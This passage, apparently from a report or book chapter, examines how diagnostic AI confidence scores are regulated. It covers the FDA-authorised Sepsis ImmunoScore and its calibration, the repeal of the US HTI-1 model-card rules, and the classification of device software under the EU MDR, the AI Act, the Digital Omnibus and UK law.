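The FDA authorised the Sepsis ImmunoScore, from the Chicago company Prenosis, on 2 April 2024, almost 11 months after receiving the application. MedTech Dive reported that it was the first AI tool for predicting and diagnosing sepsis to get the agency's authorisation, although hospitals were already using others without FDA review.

The software estimates the risk that an adult has sepsis or will develop it within 24 hours. It is for patients whose doctors suspect sepsis and have ordered a blood culture, and it gives a score from 0 to 100 and one of four risk categories. A clinician orders the score once, like a blood test, whereas the Epic model runs in the background.

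Innolitics' *Sepsis ImmunoScore* reproduces the FDA's summary of the evidence. The main study used records and stored blood samples from three hospitals that had not supplied training data. Panels of three doctors decided who had sepsis by reading the patients' charts without seeing the scores. The table covers the 698 patients in the main analysis.

| Category | Score | Stated meaning | Patients | Sepsis within 24 hours |
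|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0–12.2 | Sepsis unlikely | 232 | 7 (3%) |
| Medium | 12.2–30.6 | Sepsis possible | 157 | 20 (13%) |
| High | 30.6–87.2 | Sepsis likely | 276 | 101 (37%) |
| Very high | 87.2–100 | Sepsis very likely | 33 | 23 (70%) |

The software passed two tests, both of discrimination rather than calibration. Its AUROC had to be above 0.75, and it reached 0.81. The share of patients with sepsis also had to rise from each category to the next, with no overlap between the confidence intervals for low and high or for medium and very high.

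The scores are poorly calibrated at the top of the range. If they were probabilities, at least 87% of the 33 patients in the very high category, or about 29, should have had sepsis. Only 23 did, and the confidence interval for the rate was 51% to 84%. The developer had recalibrated the model's output with Platt scaling. The scores were probably still miscalibrated because the new patients differed from those used for the recalibration.

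The FDA dealt with this by including a warning in the listed limitations that a score of 20 does not mean a 20% chance of sepsis. The warning is accurate, but a doctor could easily forget it when looking at a "92" on a scale from 0 to 100, above the words "score for sepsis within 24 hours".

The category names can also mislead. "High" means "sepsis likely", but 63% of the patients in that category did not have sepsis within 24 hours. Of the 151 patients with sepsis, 99 already had it when the score arrived. The name is even less accurate for patients who were not yet septic at that point, since 14% of those in the high category went on to develop sepsis. In the very high category, half did (10 of 20).

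The cut-offs also reflect a judgement about treatment. The developer set the boundary between low and medium so that half of the patients without sepsis would score above it, because about half of such patients already received antibiotics within three hours of a blood culture. In the main study, 322 of the 547 patients without sepsis (59%) scored above it. The software therefore flags patients without sepsis at least as often as doctors already gave them antibiotics, but it missed only seven of the 151 sepsis cases.

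*FDA-authorized AI/ML tool for sepsis prediction*, the developer's own paper by Bhargava, López-Espina and colleagues, offers a better way to use the categories by reporting a likelihood ratio for each: 0.1 for low, 0.5 for medium, 2.1 for high and 8.3 for very high. In the study, 22% of patients had sepsis, and a very high result raises that probability to about 70%. At a hospital where only 5% of patients with a blood culture have sepsis, the same result gives odds of 0.0526 × 8.3 = 0.44, or a probability of about 30%. This rests on the same assumption as the earlier calculation for the clinic.

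The software shows more about missing inputs than most of the systems covered so far. It uses 22 inputs and won't produce a score without 12 essential ones. If any of those 12 is still missing after three and a half hours, the screen shows "No Result". If any of the other ten is unavailable, the software estimates it from the available data and the screen lists it as unavailable. Lactate is one of these ten, so Ruth's doctor would still have received a score without it, but she would have seen that the result was missing. The screen also shows which inputs raised or lowered the score, with the time of each measurement.

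The FDA attached conditions, called special controls, that apply to later software of the same type as well. In its authorisation order, FDA (2024) requires developers to:

- test the software on representative patients who were not in the training data, and report results for relevant groups
- analyse the effect of missing inputs
- show that any output presented as a risk score is monotonic, so that a higher score means a higher risk
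- demonstrate that the intended users can use the software safely and interpret its results correctly
- monitor performance after launch, look for the causes of any change and tell users how well the software currently performs

These conditions are much stricter than the advice for software that isn't a device. Device developers must show that clinicians understand the output, while the guidance for other software only suggests that usability testing may be needed in some cases. Device developers must also share the work of monitoring, which otherwise falls to the hospital. The FDA lists over-reliance on the software as a risk to patients and expects developers to reduce it through design, labelling and testing with users.

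The conditions don't include calibration. A model that scored patients at 40, 60 and 90 when their actual risks were 5%, 10% and 30% would be monotonic but poorly calibrated. The conditions also don't require a trial of whether clinicians make better decisions with the score. Such a trial would be useful because a doctor can interpret a number correctly and still give it too much weight.

### The transparency rule and its repeal

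For a short time, another federal rule covered some software that device law leaves out. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, certifies electronic record systems. Certification matters to developers because providers need certified systems to take part in a Medicare programme that affects their payments.

The HTI-1 rule added requirements for predictive tools. It took effect on 11 March 2024, and developers had to comply from 31 December 2024, according to JD Supra's *Special Report*. It covered technology that learns from example data to produce outputs such as predictions, classifications or recommendations. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), the definition applied regardless of a tool's purpose or level of risk. A long-term risk score could therefore be covered even if the FDA did not regulate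 it.

Developers of certified systems had to supply detailed information about the predictive tools included in them. ONC compared this information to a "model card", a standard summary of how an AI model works. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program and Information Blocking* (2026) notes that the requirement applied to tools supplied as part of certified health IT. A hospital that bought a separate diagnostic program from another company might not have benefited, but many hospitals get their risk scores with the record system.

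Within a year of the compliance date, the government proposed to scrap these requirements as part of a wider rule called HTI-5. It cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*. The objection is fair, because publishing information about a model helps patients only if somebody reads it and acts on it. But a year was very little time to demonstrate clinical utility, and hospital staff choosing or testing software were more likely to read the information than doctors at the bedside.

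The American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the decision support requirements as they were, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. The law firm Nelson Mullins (2025) described the model-card rules as some of the only federal transparency guardrails for AI in healthcare.

ONC published the final rule on 28 October 2026, with an effective date of 28 December 2026. It dropped much of its proposal, removing 14 of its 60 certification criteria instead of 34, but kept its plans for predictive tools. According to Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026), the revised rule drops every requirement to disclose information about these tools, along with the requirement that developers manage the tools' risks.

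The repeal and the FDA's new guidance affect some of the same software. A developer that adds a long-term risk score to a hospital record system can now sell the score without FDA review, and from the end of December 2026 the developer will not have to publish a model card. The FDA still recommends disclosure under Criterion 4 and exercises enforcement discretion only if the software meets that criterion, but the agency is unlikely to see the documents unless something prompts it to look.

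National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* advises developers of predictive tools to check their remaining obligations under customer contracts, nondiscrimination laws and, where they apply, FDA requirements. For a hospital, the contract is the most direct of these. It can require the developer to supply a reliability diagram, results for each patient group and notice of any change to the model, if the hospital asks for these terms before signing.

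## Device regulation in the European Union and the United Kingdom

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR), software is a device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis. EU law has no equivalent of the four US criteria that exclude some decision-support software from device regulation, and letting the doctor review the software's reasoning doesn't change whether it is a device. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2019-11* (2026), a guide to the official guidance, explains that the classification as a device depends almost entirely on what the manufacturer claims the software does, rather than on how it works.

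### How Rule 11 works

The MDR has four risk classes: I, IIa, IIb and III. Rule 11 puts software in class IIa if it provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment. The class rises to IIb if such a decision could lead to surgery or a serious deterioration in someone's health, and to III if it could lead to death or irreversible deterioration. (Software that monitors vital signs has its own line in the rule, and all other software is in class I.)

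Read literally, Rule 11 of Regulation (EU) 2017/745 would put most hospital diagnostic software in class III, because a missed diagnosis can kill. The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), which represents the member states, takes a more graded approach in its *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2019, revised June 2025). The guidance considers both the importance of the information and the condition of the patient, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff.

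| Patient's condition | Software diagnoses or treats | Software drives the doctor's decisions | Software only informs them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | III | IIb | IIa |
| Serious | IIb | IIa | IIa |
| Not serious | IIa | IIa | IIa |

The guidance isn't legally binding, so a court could read the rule literally. Its categories also leave room to dispute whether a program "diagnoses" a condition or merely "drives" a decision.

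### A ranked diagnosis, step by step

Suppose a company sells a tool for doctors assessing adults who arrive at an emergency department with trouble breathing. The tool reads the patient's record and shows "Pneumonia 52%, embolism 32%, heart failure 12%, lung disease flare 4%".

1. The tool is a device, because it uses one patient's data to help diagnose that patient.
2. The MDR probably applies. Laboratory tests have their own law, the In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation (IVDR), which also covers software that depends mainly on laboratory results. This tool draws on symptoms, vital signs and blood results together. A sepsis score built mostly on blood tests might fall under the IVDR instead.
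3. The tool provides information for diagnosis, so Rule 11 puts it in class IIa at least.
4. A pulmonary embolism can kill within hours, so the condition is critical. The list helps the doctor reach a diagnosis but doesn't make one, which points to class IIb. If the company claimed that the tool made the diagnosis itself, it would be in class III.
5. Any class above I needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to assess devices.
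6. Because the tool needs a notified body, it also counts as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, as the law firm Taylor Wessing explains. This adds duties but doesn't change the device class, according to OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026).

The percentages made no difference at any step. "Pneumonia 52%" on its own would probably be in the same class as the full list. In the United States, by contrast, a single diagnosis can fail a criterion that a list passes. This table compares the likely outcomes, assuming that the first two versions meet the other US criteria.

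| Version of the tool | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked list for routine appointments | Not a device | Class IIa or higher |
| Single diagnosis for routine appointments, shown only when the alternatives are highly improbable | Device under enforcement discretion | Class IIa or higher |
| Ranked list for emergencies | Regulated device | Probably class IIb |

US and EU rules differ most for tools that aren't urgent. A company could start selling one in the United States on its own judgement, but would need a certificate from an outside body to sell it in the EU.

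A European hospital may be able to find out less than an American one about diagnostic tools used in urgent cases. The FDA published a summary of the evidence for the Sepsis ImmunoScore, which shows that the tool's highest scores were too high. The MDR requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and class III devices, so the manufacturer of a class IIb tool wouldn't have to publish one.

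### The evidence behind a certificate

To get a certificate, a manufacturer needs a clinical evaluation, a documented assessment of the evidence that the device works and is safe. For software, the MDCG divides this into three parts: whether the output has an established link to the condition, whether the program processes its inputs correctly, and whether it gives useful results in the intended patients (clinical performance). Clinical performance can be measured by sensitivity and predictive values, for example.

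None of this has to involve a doctor looking at a score. The MDR generally requires a new clinical investigation only for implants and class III devices, so a class IIb tool could rely on a study of old records. Such a study can show whether the 52% was accurate, but not how doctors used it.

The MDR requires diagnostic devices to be accurate enough for their purpose and manufacturers to state the limits of that accuracy, but it doesn't mention calibration of probabilities. If a tool's output is a probability, there is a good argument that its accuracy includes its calibration. But a manufacturer could reply that the output is the ranking, and that the percentages only help doctors read it.

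How a manufacturer describes its software's confidence score could affect the evidence it needs. Simmons & Simmons' *Software under the medical devices regulations* points out that manufacturers need clinical evidence for their claims about what their software is for, and that the ban on misleading claims covers advertising. A manufacturer whose brochure described 85% as "the probability of pneumonia" would need calibration data to support that claim. Calling the same number a "match score" might avoid the claim, though a doctor working late would probably still read it as a probability.

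Manufacturers must also reduce the risk of use errors, taking into account users' training and where they work. The usual standard for this is IEC 62366-1, which RAPath's *Software as a Medical Device (SaMD)* lists among the references for device software. Following the standard involves watching representative users carry out realistic tasks. Such a test could well show that doctors mistake a confidence of 52% for a measure of how ill the patient is.

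Usability testing may not reveal over-reliance on the software. A doctor who reads a confidence of 85% correctly, believes it and misses a clot has used the screen much as its designers intended, so the manufacturer may not count this as a use error. Usability tests are also small. If each clinician had a one in ten chance of following a particular piece of wrong advice, there would be a 21% chance that nobody in a test of 15 clinicians followed it.

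### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act places duties on the provider, who is normally the manufacturer, and on the "deployer", which for Ruth's tool is the hospital. Device law has no deployer role and refers instead to the "user", the person who operates the device. GMP Publishing notes that the official questions and answers on how the two laws fit together, MDCG (2025), have to distinguish the terms. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments, changed parts of the Act in July 2026, but the four articles that matter most for confidence scores are largely unchanged.

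Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that deployers can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's accuracy, the metrics used to measure it and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. Where appropriate, they must also describe the system's performance for particular groups of patients and the input data it needs.

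For a confidence score, this should at least mean explaining what the number represents. If a score of 20 doesn't mean a 20% chance of sepsis, the instructions would have to make that clear. The manufacturer's choice of metric determines whether they must also warn about a change in prevalence. A manufacturer that reported only the AUROC, which needn't change when the disease is rarer, could leave the warning out by arguing that prevalence doesn't affect its stated accuracy.

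Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee the system while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, override it, and "remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act, unlike the MDR, mentions by name.

But a paragraph in the manual and a training video might be enough to meet the awareness requirement, even though similar training didn't stop pathologists from missing carcinomas in the larynx experiment. The requirement for effective oversight is more promising. Article 9 requires providers to test that a system complies with this whole group of requirements, using metrics they have set in advance. This suggests that a manufacturer would have to test oversight as well as accuracy, which it probably couldn't do without clinicians. But the Act doesn't mention a study with clinicians or specify how many wrong answers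 they would have to catch, and a manufacturer could argue that checking the screen design is enough.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy throughout the system's life, and the provider must declare that level and the metrics in the instructions. The article doesn't define accuracy or mention calibration, and it leaves measurement methods to be developed later, so the Act doesn't clearly require a manufacturer to show that its software's confidence percentages are right. The article also addresses feedback loops, but only in systems that keep learning after launch. That provision would cover the model that learned from the deaths of patients who were refused ECMO only if the model updated itself.

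Technical standards could settle the question of calibration. A manufacturer that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply with the law. The amended text reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) now requires the European Commission to ask the standards bodies for standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and device law together. A standard that required a reliability diagram for any output presented as a probability would help doctors more than the wording of Article 15 does.

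**Article 26** requires hospitals to follow the system's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and ensure that any input data they control are relevant and sufficiently representative. A hospital that linked "respiratory rate" to a field only the intensive care unit fills in would probably breach the input data requirement. Hospitals must also monitor the system according to its instructions. If they have reason to think it presents a risk, they must suspend its use and tell the provider and the authorities.

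The article requires less than the local testing described earlier. It does not require a silent trial, a local calibration check or a count of how many wrong answers clinicians accept. Hospitals monitor the system according to the manufacturer's instructions, so they are less likely to check calibration if the instructions omit it. Hospitals that control the system's automatic logs must keep them for at least six months, but interval cancers take two or three years to appear.

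The Omnibus weakened one relevant duty. Providers and hospitals previously had to ensure that staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". They now have to take measures to support its development, but don't have to guarantee any particular level. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) justifies this change by citing the burden on smaller organisations.

The Omnibus also made it easier to test calibration by ethnicity, a useful check that requires sensitive personal data. Hospitals may now process such data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, with safeguards such as access controls and deletion, but the Omnibus doesn't require them to look for bias.

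### Which date applies

The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the duties start on 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses, and on 2 August 2028 for products that other EU safety laws already cover. The later date applies to medical devices, as Paul Weiss confirms, and therefore to Ruth's tool.

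A version of the tool that set the order in which a doctor sees patients could be an exception and face the December 2027 date, because Annex III includes systems for triaging patients in emergency care.

The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a "safety component". This doesn't help a diagnostic program, because the program is itself the device, but it could help with extra features, such as one that only makes the software run faster.

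The new duties generally do not apply to products already on the market until their design changes significantly. In 2029, a hospital could therefore still be using a tool that has never had to meet Articles 13 to 15. Orrick adds that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, which could affect public hospitals.

### The reform that could take devices out

The AI Act's high-risk duties may never apply in their present form to medical devices. On 16 December 2025, the European Commission proposed a reform of the device regulations that would move them from Section A of the Act's Annex I, where the high-risk duties apply alongside device law, to Section B, where those duties don't apply.

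For products in Section B, Articles 13, 14, 15 and 26 would stop applying directly. Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* explains that specific requirements would return only if the Commission adopted an act to restore them. Under the proposal, the Commission would write AI requirements into the annexes of the device regulations, taking the AI Act into account, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act exemptions for medical devices*.

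The European Parliament had already tried to make this move through the Omnibus, voting for it by a large majority on 26 March 2026, as Medical Device Network reported. But the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, wanted to keep both sets of rules. The compromise left devices in Section A and gave the Commission a narrower power. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where it will limit individual AI Act duties because device law already gives equal or better protection. It can limit Articles 13, 14 and 15 this way, but not Article 26.

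The wider reform is still in progress. On 3 December 2026 the Parliament's health committee adopted its position by 28 votes to 3, with 6 abstentions, and the full Parliament was due to vote between 14 and 17 December, according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. Negotiations with the Council will follow. The committee supports removing duplicated AI requirements and wants the Commission to propose rules tailored to AI devices. It also wants health institutions to have rules on documentation and on human oversight of high-risk devices.

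National governments haven't settled their position. In June, the Council of the EU's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026) reported that several supported a single framework for AI devices, while some wanted to add to the Commission's proposed powers to set AI requirements. The reform would also revise software classification. Arnold & Porter doesn't expect the Parliament's draft to let much more software into class I (*Virtual And Digital Health Digest*, 2026), so Ruth's tool would probably still need a notified body.

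If the reform takes effect before August 2028, devices could be removed from the AI Act's high-risk regime before its rules apply to them. If it takes effect later, manufacturers might have to comply with one set of rules and then switch to another. A commentator quoted by Medical Device Network expects a "disorderly transition".

### Duplication or a missing safeguard

Manufacturers argue that the two laws make them prove the same things twice. *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, by the industry's trade association MedTech Europe, gives the example of AI software that helps pathologists detect cancer. The manufacturer must already demonstrate clinical validity and monitor the software after launch, so a separate AI assessment would not add "a single meaningful patient safety check". Health commissioner Olivér Várhelyi also wants all the AI rules for devices in device law, for legal clarity,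 according to Calea Europeană's *Comisarul european pentru sănătate*.

The concern about paperwork has some merit, though the AI Act already reduces the burden. The notified body that assesses the device also checks the AI requirements in the same procedure, and manufacturers can use one quality system for both sets of requirements. The remaining paperwork is mostly the extra content the Act requires.

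The pathology example is a poor choice, because ordinary evidence of accuracy can miss automation bias of the kind seen in the larynx experiment. A check for that bias would be useful, but it is unclear whether Article 14 would lead to one. If manufacturers can comply by adding a warning to the manual, the industry is right that the second law adds work without making patients safer.

MedTech Europe says that the safeguards, including human oversight and transparency, would stay intact inside device law. That depends on rules the Commission hasn't written yet. The hospital's duties are harder to guarantee, because device law mainly regulates manufacturers. When the Commission writes rules for products in Section B, the AI Act usually requires it to take account of Articles 8 to 15, but not Article 26, which sets out those duties. The oversight rules that the health committee wants for health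 institutions would help to fill that gap.

Others are wary of the reform as a whole. The International Diabetes Federation's *Simplifying the EU medical devices framework* (2026) argues that patient safety must remain central to the framework, and several governments told the Council they were cautious about the combined effect of so many simplifications. Most of their concerns aren't specific to AI, but they apply to it. A confidence score can drift after launch, so a reform that lightens checks before sale needs good monitoring afterwards.

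### The United Kingdom

Great Britain has kept the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which are based on older EU directives and have no Rule 11. Much diagnostic software falls in class I under these rules, so the manufacturer can itself declare that the software complies and register it with the regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). Northern Ireland follows the MDR. Ruth's tool might therefore need a notified body's certificate in Belfast but no outside approval in Birmingham.

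The MHRA has long planned to put riskier software in higher classes. The EU is moving in the other direction on some requirements. The UK government's *COM 2025 1023 EU MDR EU IVDR Explanatory Memorandum* concludes that the EU's reform would broadly bring its law closer to current policy in Great Britain.

Since June 2025, manufacturers selling devices in Great Britain have had to follow stricter rules on collecting information about how their devices perform in use and on reporting serious incidents. In England, NHS safety standards require both the supplier of a health IT system and the organisation that uses it to keep a record of hazards and make a safety case. A hospital could list over-reliance on a confidence score as a hazard, although the standards don't prescribe how to test for it.

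In the AI Airlock programme, the MHRA works with companies to test possible answers to difficult regulatory questions before the rules are settled. The first five technologies, chosen in December 2024, included a tool that predicts severe outcomes in chronic lung disease and a service for monitoring AI in hospitals. Arnold & Porter's digest reports that the programme's outputs published in summer 2026 highlight difficulties in deciding whether a product is a device, defining its intended purpose and managing it as it changes.

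All three difficulties affect language-model tools. A company may intend its program for breathing problems, but a doctor can describe a rash and get a diagnosis with a percentage. When the company updates the underlying model, evidence that the old percentages were calibrated may no longer apply. In July 2026 the MHRA also published guidance on when software that listens to consultations and writes notes counts as a device. That boundary matters because the same program could easily go on to suggest a diagnosis.

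In September 2025 the MHRA set up a National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare to advise it on a new framework. From December 2025 to February 2026 the commission sought evidence on how to modernise the rules, keep patients safe as AI systems change, and divide responsibility between regulators, companies, health organisations and individuals. Article 26 partly settles the last question for EU hospitals. Great Britain's device regulations have no equivalent of that article or of Article 14's reference to automation bias.
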